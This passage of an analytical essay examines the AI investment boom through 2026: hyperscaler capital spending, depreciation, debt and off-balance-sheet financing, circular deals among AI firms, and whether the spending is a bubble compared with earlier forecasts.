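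The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from about 20 at the end of 2023 to 950 in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later. But Nolan reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

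ChatGPT still did much to start the boom. It showed investors and businesses that ordinary people wanted to use language models, and it brought in most of the early revenue. But a forecaster who in 2022 foresaw the chatbot and its $20 subscription would still have failed to predict most of what customers were paying by 2026.

### Did people want the largest models?

Some analysts still saw weak demand after ChatGPT appeared. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* states that "demand for the largest models is slowing". The summary has no date, but CSET published the full report in December 2023, when OpenAI was already reporting 100 million weekly users. CSET's evidence was that the compute used to train the largest models had grown more slowly since the start of the decade, and that developers using the public model repository Hugging Face overwhelmingly downloaded models smaller than the largest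 available.

The slowdown in training compute began before ChatGPT, and it is weak evidence about demand because developers decide how large a model to train before customers see it. The download figures are even weaker evidence. Anyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it, which favours small models. The most capable models weren't on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs and keep the files private. Download counts also treat a student trying out a model the same as a company that uses one all day.

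CSET was more careful than the quotation suggests, since it still called scaling a "viable path" to progress and argued that small gains in performance might justify further investment. It also expected developers to find ways to make smaller models perform as well as larger ones, which they have done to a considerable extent. But demand for compute can be high even when demand for the largest models is limited, because the computing needed to serve customers depends on how much they use a model as well as on its size. A small model with many users can need more chips than a large one with few.

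Spending has so far risen as models have become cheaper to use. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, but usage grew so much that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Its compute costs rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion over the same period.

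## Why did the largest technology companies spend beyond their research budgets?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI. Their research budgets didn't limit this spending because the companies bought data centres as long-lived assets and paid for them mainly with cash from their existing businesses. They had customers for much of the new capacity, and they probably thought building too little would cost them more than building too much.

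### Research is an expense, a data centre is an asset

A company subtracts researchers' salaries from its profit in the year it pays them. Spending on data centres and chips is capital expenditure, or capex. The company subtracts their cost gradually over the years it expects to use them, through a yearly charge called depreciation.

Suppose a company pays researchers $6 billion and pays another $6 billion for servers in the same year. The researchers' pay lowers that year's profit by $6 billion. If the company expects the servers to last six years, they lower profit by only $1 billion that year and in each of the next five.

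The expected life is partly a judgement. Alphabet (2020) wrote off its servers over three years, which would double the yearly charge in this example. By 2026 it generally used six years, according to earnings-call remarks in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

| Alphabet | Capex | Depreciation | Depreciation as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $13.2 billion | $6.1 billion | 46% |
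| 2018 | $25.1 billion | $8.2 billion | 32% |
| 2019 | $23.5 billion | $10.9 billion | 46% |
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | $13.5 billion | 43% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $21.1 billion | 23% |

The capex figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, and the depreciation figures for those years come from edgar.tools. Much of each year's depreciation is for equipment bought earlier, so when capex rises quickly, profit takes years to reflect the full expense. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30 percent to $40.6 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), although the company spent more cash than its operations brought in.

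Carey based his $20 billion ceiling on Google's R&D spending of $16.6 billion. Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2017 was about 80% of that amount, so including it would have nearly doubled his figure for the company.

Operating cash flow, the cash left after a company pays its running costs, including its researchers, is a better measure still. Alphabet's was $37.1 billion in 2017, and it spent 36 percent of that on capex, so it could have almost tripled its capex without borrowing or cutting research. In 2019 it spent $18.4 billion on share buybacks, nearly as much as Carey's ceiling. Large American companies in general had money to spare before the boom. S&P Global (2026) found that the cash held by S&P 500 companies reached 3.3 times their yearly capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.

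The ratio of capex to R&D has certainly risen since 2017. Alphabet's total expenses were $87 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including depreciation, sales staff and payments to advertising partners. Even if half of that had been R&D, capex would have been 1.2 times R&D. R&D would have had to make up three quarters of total expenses to keep the ratio at its 2017 level.

R&D budgets are relevant because they measure how much profit a company will give up each year for uncertain results. Carey was asking about a single experiment. Many experiments produce nothing a company can sell, but the company still has the computers afterward.

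Depreciation only delays the cost, though. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in a year, with 65 percent going on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last about 20, it must charge roughly $25 billion a year against profit. Three such years would bring the annual charge to about $75 billion. Alphabet could afford that at its current profits, but only as long as either its other businesses or the new data centres earn enough to cover it.

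### What the four companies are spending

Companies define capex slightly differently. Some include finance leases, which let them get equipment now and pay for it over time. Fitzgerald includes these leases, and by his count the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Share of revenue | Share of operating cash flow | Plan for 2026 |
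|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | 39% | 125% (over 12 months) | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | 40% | 121% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | unknown | below 100% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | 54% | about 106% | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's figures are Fitzgerald's totals minus the figures for the other three companies. The revenue shares use the companies' reported sales, including those in Meta (2026). The cash-flow shares for Amazon and Meta are calculated from free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex). Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives negative free cash flow of $2.1 billion for Meta's quarter. Alphabet's share comes from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative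 $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

The four companies' capex rose from an average of 12.7 percent of revenue in 2021 to 17.2 percent in 2024, according to Ramaswamy's *Big Tech's Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*. Even the 2024 figure was higher than the share of revenue that oil and gas companies spent at the peak of their mid-2010s boom.

Capex can't keep outgrowing cash flow without other sources of money. Epoch AI fitted trends to the filings of the four companies and Oracle, and found that capex had grown about 70 percent a year since the second quarter of 2023, while operating cash flow had grown 23 percent. If those trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year, but it happened earlier at both. One quarter is weak evidence,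 and a fine and a large inventory bill also reduced Alphabet's cash flow. Still, further growth in the companies' capex now depends on borrowing, selling shares or using up savings.

The companies have also underestimated their own spending. In January 2026 their plans for the year totaled a little over $640 billion, including Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. By July the total was at least $720 billion. Early in the year, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extrapolated the trend to $770 billion for the four companies plus Oracle, but noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. Oracle's capex is probably about $40 billion, which would bring the current total very close to the trend.

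For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely. That would be about 37 percent growth, roughly half the 2026 rate. Alphabet already has $1.08 trillion of future obligations, some extending past 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

### The pause in 2023

Capex didn't jump immediately after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022 and 2023, it fell from 12.4 to 9.2 percent of revenue at Amazon, from 26.9 to 20.2 percent at Meta, and from 11.0 to 10.5 percent at Alphabet. Amazon and Meta also spent less in dollars. Only Microsoft's share rose, from about 12 to 13 percent. In 2024 the share rose at all four companies, most of all at Microsoft, where it reached 22 percent.

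Most of the growth in capex in the three years after ChatGPT's launch came late in that period. Capex at the four companies and Oracle was $162 billion in 2022, according to Voronoi. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the four without Oracle at $251 billion in 2024, which implies growth of about a quarter a year, and at $416 billion in 2025, a rise of 66 percent in one year. Some accounts date the surge earlier. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth in capex and capacity had been especially strong since ChatGPT's launch, which is true of the three years taken together.

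The quiet year also affects estimates of how fast spending grew. By Voronoi's figures, the five companies' capex grew about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 70 percent is much higher partly because it starts in the spring of 2023, when spending was low.

The delay isn't surprising, because companies were settling their 2023 budgets and cutting costs when ChatGPT came out, and a large data centre takes more than a few months to build. Amazon was probably also cutting back on warehouses after expanding too fast during the pandemic, which would have hidden any early increase in AI spending. At the end of 2023, the yearly totals showed little sign of a boom.

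### How much of it is for AI?

None of the companies reports AI capex separately. Amazon's total is the hardest to interpret because it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65 percent, of Amazon's third-quarter capex. Some of that was for ordinary cloud computing. Alphabet says the vast majority of its capex is technical infrastructure to support AI.

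There are two simple ways to estimate the overall share:

- **By company:** If AI takes 60 percent of Amazon's capex, 85 percent of Alphabet's, 90 percent of Microsoft's and 95 percent of Meta's, it accounts for about $590 billion of the $730 billion planned for 2026, or 81 percent.
- **By growth:** If the companies still spend about $160 billion a year on everything they were buying in 2022, and all the growth since then is AI, the share is 78 percent.

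The close agreement is partly luck. The percentages in the first method are guesses, and the second method ignores the AI computers that companies were already buying in 2022 and the growth of their other businesses since then. Anything from 70 to 90 percent seems plausible.

Nvidia's sales offer a check on the capex figures. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That equals about 29 percent of the four companies' capex, although the quarters don't match exactly and Nvidia may count other companies as hyperscalers.

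Nvidia's 29 percent share of the four companies' spending is consistent with around 80 percent of that spending going to AI. At 80 percent, the companies spent about $168 billion on AI in the quarter. If they divided it the way Alphabet divides its infrastructure spending, about $109 billion went to servers and networking, and Nvidia's sales would be a little over half of that. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so it makes sense that Nvidia didn't get the rest.

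Nvidia's figures also show that the boom has spread beyond the largest companies. Sales to other data-centre customers, including smaller AI cloud companies and industrial firms, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71 percent. Nvidia doesn't expect demand to fall soon. It forecasts revenue growth of about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

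### Building too little or too much

Amazon and Meta both defended spending on AI well ahead of the returns. On Amazon's earnings call in October 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy said that it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity didn't work that way. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*, reports that he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and argued that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. Meta told investors that its Muse AI models were very expensive to run, but that it expected to cut that cost more than tenfold within a year and to make the models profitable once they had enough revenue.

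The argument for treating AI computing as strategic infrastructure is that a company's market position may depend on having enough capacity, so it should build before it knows how much it will need. If it builds too little, it may lose customers for good, but it can rent out any excess, use it for other products or build less the next year.

Let *W* be what a company loses if it builds and demand turns out to be weak, and *L* what it loses if it doesn't build and demand turns out to be strong. If *p* is the probability of strong demand, building has the lower expected loss when:

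*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

A company considering $100 billion of new capacity might spend $65 billion on servers and $35 billion on buildings, the same split as Alphabet. If demand arrives two years late, the buildings lose little value, but the servers lose about 48 percent at the rate Cottier and colleagues use for AI chips, so *W* is roughly $31 billion. If missing strong demand would cost the company $60 billion in profit because its customers would go elsewhere, it should build when the probability of strong demand is above 34 percent, even if it thinks strong demand is unlikely.

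The company has much more reason to build if it has rivals. Without them, its customers would have to wait until it caught up, so missing the demand might cost it only $10 billion, and it should build only if the probability of that demand was above 76 percent. With the same forecast, the company would wait if it were a monopoly but build if it had competitors. None of the early spending ceilings accounted for this, because they were based on budgets or cash balances, which are the same size whether or not a competitor is building.

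The argument has two weaknesses. First, if several companies overbuild at once, none of them will easily rent out spare capacity. If the servers in the example became worthless, *W* would be $65 billion and the threshold would rise to 52 percent. Second, four companies could each sensibly build enough for 40 percent of the market, leaving the industry with far more capacity than it needs.

It's also unclear whether a lost position would be permanent. Jassy himself expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them, sometimes within one application. That suggests a company whose model falls behind could win customers back. Cloud customers are probably less likely to switch, since moving a business's data and software is a lot of work. Jassy says customers who keep their data with AWS tend to run AI there too, and then buy more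 ordinary computing and storage. The case for building early is therefore stronger for a cloud company than for one that only sells access to a model.

### Customers, rivals or governments?

The companies mostly give customer demand as the reason. Alphabet said in its 2025 results that its 2026 capex plan was meant to meet customer demand and take advantage of growing opportunities. Good evidence supports this explanation. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion. AWS grew 39 percent, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and had $578 billion in signed contracts still to fulfil. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing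 3Q results*).

Signed contracts are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because some of the largest customers are AI developers that depend on investors. OpenAI, one of the companies that signed new agreements with AWS in the quarter, still spends far more than it earns. Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon, which owns a stake in it. The chips are in use, but part of the demand would disappear if investors stopped funding the developers.

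Customer demand also can't explain Meta's spending, because Meta earns its money from advertising and has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. Its capex grew 80 percent, much faster than Microsoft's. In the third quarter, Meta's costs rose 68 percent and its operating income fell 37 percent, even though revenue grew 26 percent. A company that was only filling orders wouldn't accept that drop in income. Meta is evidently spending to gain a position in a future market or to keep its present one.

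Alphabet also has a business to protect. Search and related advertising brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, about half of its revenue. If people moved a tenth of that business to rival chatbots, Alphabet would lose about $25 billion a year. Avoiding such a loss could justify building many data centres, even if they earned little directly.

Fear of displacement is hard to measure, and executives have good reason to call it opportunity. But they are spending despite some shareholder resistance. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading after its third-quarter results, and Alphabet's fell sharply too, partly because investors worried about how much cash both companies were using. Only Microsoft, of the four companies, lowered its 2026 plan in October. Fitzgerald attributes the $5 billion cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

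Government encouragement seems to be a much smaller factor. Public incentives can make a data centre cheaper, and Amazon subtracts some of these incentives from its reported purchases of property and equipment. But governments are not the main customers, unlike with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Amazon names 23 organisations in its list of new AWS agreements, and NATO is the only one run by governments.

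Customer demand therefore best explains most of the recent spending at the three cloud companies. Rivalry better explains why they build capacity before customers have contracted for it, and why Meta spends so much without a comparable cloud business.

### Compared with the railways and Apollo

The four companies' planned capex for 2026 equals about 2.3 percent of US gross domestic product, which is about $32 trillion. Around 80 percent of that capex is for AI, or 1.8 percent of GDP. The Apollo program cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the four companies plan to spend more than four times as much on AI, relative to the economy, as the government spent on Apollo that year.

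The two figures cover slightly different things. The Apollo figure is US government spending on one programme. The companies' capex is worldwide and pays for computers that serve customers as well as computers that train models. The capex figure also leaves out Oracle, smaller cloud companies and data centres that the four companies rent from others. Meta, for instance, owns only a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease them when they are finished.

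The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated in 2025 that capex on AI data centres was around 20 percent of peak railway spending, with both measured as shares of GDP. He also repeated another analyst's guess that AI capex might be about 2 percent of US GDP that year. That analyst started from Nvidia's data-centre sales and applied a multiplier to include the further economic activity that the spending causes. Without any multiplier, the four companies' capex in 2025 was about 1.4 percent of GDP. The 20 percent estimate puts the railway peak at about 7 percent of GDP if it refers to the 1.4 percent figure, and about 10 percent if it refers to the 2 percent figure. The four companies' 2026 capex would be between a quarter and a third of that peak.

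Kedrosky thought the comparison with railways was also too favourable to AI because railways lasted for a century, while data centres need new hardware every few years. If the four companies divide their spending as Alphabet does, about $475 billion of their 2026 capex will go on servers and networking equipment with a useful life of around six years. Unless computing gets cheaper, they will have to spend that amount again in the early 2030s just to keep the capacity they are adding this year.

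## How did borrowing raise the limit, and is the spending a bubble?

Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing in the first ten months of 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The four largest companies still cover nearly nine tenths of their capital spending with their own cash, so borrowing has made the most difference to companies with less cash, such as Oracle, Anthropic and the developers who build data centres for others. Investors may well lose some of this money, but the low forecasts would still be wrong, because they were about how much companies would spend, not whether investors would profit.

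### Spending more than a year's cash

A data centre costs a lot in the year a company builds it and earns money for years afterwards. To build before that income arrives, the company can use savings, sell shares or borrow, or it can rent a data centre that someone else has paid for.

Suppose a company has $100 billion of operating cash flow and borrows another $100 billion at 5 percent. It can invest $200 billion that year, and the interest reduces the next year's cash by only $5 billion. A forecaster who took the cash flow as the limit would underestimate the company's possible investment by half.

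Borrowing raises the limit only temporarily, though. If lenders won't let the company owe more than $300 billion, it can borrow this much each year for three years. After that, it can spend only its cash flow minus $15 billion of interest, unless its income has grown.

Until 2026 the largest companies had less need to borrow because so much cash was coming in, according to the US Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. Amazon's free cash flow was $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025, but fell to minus $42.4 billion a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta also spent more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, as 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉*. Meta's shares fell after it reported earnings that looked strong at first glance. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative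 free cash flow club*, took this as a sign that investors were growing wary of spending on data centres.

Together the four companies spent about $210 billion on capex in the quarter. Their operating cash flow covered roughly 87 percent of that, leaving them about $26 billion short. S&P Global Ratings expects these four, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

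Companies began borrowing heavily before they ran short of cash. The bonds of large US technology companies passed $100 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Most of the bonds ran for more than five years, which secured money for projects that take several years to build. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) predicted in *Financing the AI boom* that the size of their investment plans would force companies to move from cash to debt.

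### Where the outside money comes from

Corporate bonds are the simplest source of borrowed money. The company borrows in its own name and owes the money whatever happens to the data centre. In August 2026 Alphabet was preparing to sell $25 billion of bonds, as Prior (2026) reports in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had already sold about $194 billion that year.

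A company can also leave the borrowing to a separate company that owns the data centre. Outside investors put up most of the equity, and private credit funds, which lend directly instead of through a bank, often supply the debt. The technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana this way in October 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Because the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent of the venture, the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds had a strong A+ rating but paid 6.58 percent interest, which would be about $1.8 billion a year on $27 billion.

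Ordinary long leases work much the same way, except that the tenant doesn't have to own any of the building. At the end of 2025, the five largest US hyperscalers owed $969 billion in future data-centre rent, according to Moody's figures quoted in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Of that, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't started, which US accounting rules keep off the balance sheet until the tenant can use the building.

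Landlords and their lenders worry more about tenants with weak credit, so a company with stronger credit sometimes guarantees the rent. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Nvidia had promised to pay up to $105 billion if tenants at a campus in Ohio became insolvent or stopped paying. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years.

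Suppliers also invest in their customers. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 is an early example, since OpenAI rented its computers from Microsoft and some of the money came back as revenue. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55 percent of the investment in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Companies that also traded with each other accounted for 46 percent of the value of deals between AI firms. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about a quarter of the investment came from a supplier or customer of the firm receiving it.

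Companies make such deals for ordinary reasons. A chip buyer wants to secure its supply, and a supplier often knows more about a customer's prospects than an outside investor does. But the supplier can no longer treat the customer's orders as independent evidence of demand.

### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying?

The largest known loan secured on chips dates from June 2026, when the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* explains how it works:

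1. A new company, which Apollo's financing arm owns, borrows the $35 billion from investors.
2. The new company buys AI chips made by Broadcom and keeps them as its property.
3. Anthropic leases the chips, and its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the chips.
5. If the sale brings in less than the outstanding debt, Broadcom has promised to make up the difference.

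Suppose Anthropic stops after two years, when $25 billion of the debt is left. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, chips that cost $35 billion would be worth about $18 billion, which is $7 billion less than the remaining debt. If other AI companies were in trouble and selling their own chips, the price might be half that, and the shortfall would be $16 billion.

The investors don't share this risk equally. Holders of the senior notes, which the company must repay first, rely on Broadcom's guarantee and accepted an interest rate close to what Broadcom itself pays. Holders of the junior notes rely on the chips, so they lose money if the chips sell badly. Senior investors should lose money only if Broadcom can't pay either, but that is more likely than it looks, because Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips and its sales would probably be falling when lenders called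 on the guarantee.

The deal shows how borrowing raises the limit for a company that doesn't yet have a long record of profits. Anthropic gets $35 billion of equipment without paying upfront, and lenders charge less because of Broadcom's credit. A forecaster looking only at Anthropic's accounts would have missed this financing.

### How much have companies borrowed?

Estimates for 2026 differ because they cover different borrowers and kinds of debt.

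| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $130 billion | debt for advanced computing (Federal Reserve) |
| 2025 | over $100 billion | bonds of the largest US technology companies (BIS) |
| 2026, to July | $489 billion | AI-related debt (Goldman Sachs) |
| 2026, to late October | $368 billion | bonds of hyperscalers and data-centre developers |
| 2026, to October | over $680 billion | debt for advanced computing (Federal Reserve) |

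The Goldman Sachs figure comes from 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026), which also reports that cloud companies issued only about 40 percent of the debt directly. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026) reports the $368 billion and that it was more than six times the amount a year earlier. That implies borrowing of at most $61 billion by late October 2025, so much of that year's borrowing probably came in its last two months.

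The Federal Reserve's figures, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, are the most complete, but they omit some private loans. They include private securities that large investors can resell but exclude another class of private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Private data-centre deals totalled nearly $200 billion between early 2025 and July 2026, and it's unclear how much of that the Fed counted. The Fed puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion, so companies issued roughly 60 percent of it in those ten months of 2026.

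Cotra estimated in 2020 that a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project to build transformative AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle were together worth roughly $18 trillion at the end of 2025, so her range implies they could borrow between $1.8 trillion and $9 trillion. Their debt is about $800 billion, or between 4 and 5 percent of their value. That is below the bottom of her range, even though it includes some debt unrelated to AI.

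The same seven companies also have more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments. If all of that counted as borrowing on top of their existing debt, the total would be about $3.8 trillion, or 21 percent of their value.

That test is too harsh, because the $3 trillion adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and some of the payments may never come due. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for others made up only about 4 percent. An order for next year's chips is closer to planned capex than to a loan. The large companies have probably used less than half of the room that Cotra allowed, and most of them much less.

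Some companies have used far more. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal about 60 percent of its $1.5 trillion valuation in November 2026. Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, against $31 billion of cash. By July 2026 its shares had lost more than half their value since June, and S&P had lowered its rating to BBB-, one step above junk. Oracle would reach Cotra's 50 percent if its market value fell to about $300 billion. Oracle's experience suggests that lenders get nervous well before a company reaches the top of her range. Her limit also shrinks when share prices fall, which is when companies that have overspent need to borrow the most.

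### The case that investors have overspent

A defender of the low forecasts could argue, with serious evidence, that the forecasters correctly judged how much spending was sensible and that investors then invested irrationally.

AI chips lose value quickly. If Alphabet's split of spending is typical, about $384 billion of the four companies' AI capex in 2026 is for servers and networking. If the companies write off this equipment evenly over six years, it would still be worth $256 billion in their accounts after two years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, buyers would then pay only about $199 billion for it. The European Central Bank (ECB) worries that some loans will outlast the equipment they financed.

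AI revenue is also small compared with the investment. The four companies' AI capex for 2026 is about $590 billion. Depreciation on it would be around $74 billion a year if the servers last six years, and an 8 percent return for investors would add $47 billion. The total is $121 billion a year before electricity and staff, or $153 billion if the servers last only four years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, their revenue would be $108 billion a year, less than even the lower estimate, which counts only 2026 capex.

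Some of the reported demand comes from money that the sellers supplied. The ECB says that when chipmakers finance their customers' purchases, this inflates the revenue that both sides expect. Alphabet and Amazon have also reported gains from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic, which buys computing from Amazon. Quartz (2026) reports that the BIS is also concerned that companies disclose so little about these deals that some may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

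The ECB also compared AI finance with the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007, Citigroup had to bring $49 billion of assets back onto its balance sheet from separate companies it had set up to hold them. The ECB thinks disappointing earnings could do the same to AI companies, but more slowly, by moving debts now held elsewhere into their accounts. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheet. The Fed counts $3 trillion, partly because it leaves out Anthropic.

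High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit and utilities, though much of that would survive an AI crash. In a Fed survey of 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, 87 percent named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May.

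### The case that the demand is real

The best evidence against a bubble is the cloud companies' revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose 39 percent at AWS, 48 percent at Microsoft Azure, and 103 percent at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was $110 billion, about $39 billion more than a year earlier, which is equivalent to an extra $157 billion a year. That increase exceeds the $121 billion calculated above, and most of the equipment used to earn it must date from 2025 and early 2026, when the companies were spending less.

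The growth is also profitable so far. AWS and Google Cloud made a combined operating profit of $28.9 billion in the quarter, after depreciation. Meta's operating income fell 37 percent, but it would have risen about 11 percent without $9.9 billion of legal costs.

Customers are using the capacity. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as a year earlier. Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49 to 50 percent in the next quarter. The Fed compares the current boom to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, but companies then laid far more optical fibre than anyone used for years.

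Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfil, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and AWS has $578 billion. These contracts are weaker evidence of demand than current use, because some of the largest customers may not be able to pay. Anthropic's commitments alone equal about 70 percent of the two companies' combined total, although some of those commitments are to other suppliers.

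Circular finance is too small to explain the cloud companies' growth. Suppose OpenAI spent all $45 billion of the cash it reportedly expects to use up in 2026 at AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. That would be about 10 percent of their combined revenue at the third-quarter rate, and 29 percent of the past year's increase. Losing it would hurt the cloud companies, but most of their growth would remain. Anthropic now receives more from customers than it spends on compute, so its purchases no longer depend on investors as they did in 2025.

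Google Cloud's growth is a little more suspect than the others', because part of it came from selling its own AI chips outright. Those buyers may not need more chips next year, while customers who rent computing usually keep paying.

On balance, the evidence doesn't support calling the whole boom a bubble, in the sense of investment that will never earn back its cost. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have growing revenue and profits to set against their spending. The case for expecting to recover the money is much weaker for Oracle, for OpenAI and for lenders whose repayment depends on the resale price of chips. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees thought in January 2026 that the risks to the financial system were moderate, but they warned that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied, and companies have borrowed a great deal since then.

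It's also too early to judge the latest spending. Most of the equipment bought in late 2026 has earned almost nothing yet, and the good results come from earlier, smaller investments. Revenue could keep growing quickly for another year and still fall short of what the companies need to earn on the much larger sums they are spending now.

### What would a crash change?

A crash in 2027 wouldn't change what companies spent in 2025. XPT forecasters were asked how much the largest AI experiment would cost by certain dates, so a $490 million run counts whether or not it earns the money back. If they meant that nobody *should* spend so much, they didn't answer the question they were asked.

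Someone who expects a bubble should usually forecast more spending, because a bubble involves overspending. The XPT team that thought companies might be "about to come to their senses" may still be right that the returns will be poor, but it was wrong about how soon investors would stop.

A lasting crash would leave Cotra's forecast further off than the superforecasters'. If the largest training run stayed at Grok 4's $490 million until 2035, the superforecasters' figure of about $100 million for 2030 would still be nearly five times too low, while Cotra's figure of about $22 billion for 2035 would be more than 40 times too high.

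Compute could also keep growing for a while after spending stopped. Owners of idle chips would rather rent them cheaply than earn nothing, and if rental prices halved, the same budget would buy twice as much compute. But compute has recently doubled about every five months, so halving prices would sustain that pace for only about five months, and a crash that lasted several years would slow compute growth too.

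How long the spending lasts depends heavily on whether revenue catches up with it before lenders stop funding it. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could require investment of 3.6 percent of GDP every year through 2032, increasingly paid for with debt. By comparison, the four largest companies' total capex in 2026 is about 2.3 percent of US GDP.

Even if investors lost confidence, spending probably wouldn't collapse at once, because companies can't easily cancel many of the contracts they have signed. More than $1 trillion of leases have yet to begin, and the rent due on them will rise over the next few years unless the tenants default.

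## How do computers bought for customers end up paying for training?

The same AI chips can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer users' requests, or they can be rented to other companies. A company that buys chips mainly for customers can use some of them to train a model for a few months, then return them to customer work. Training then accounts for only those months of the chips' cost, and customers pay for the rest. Two of the early forecasts mentioned this but made little use of it.

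### One fleet, several jobs

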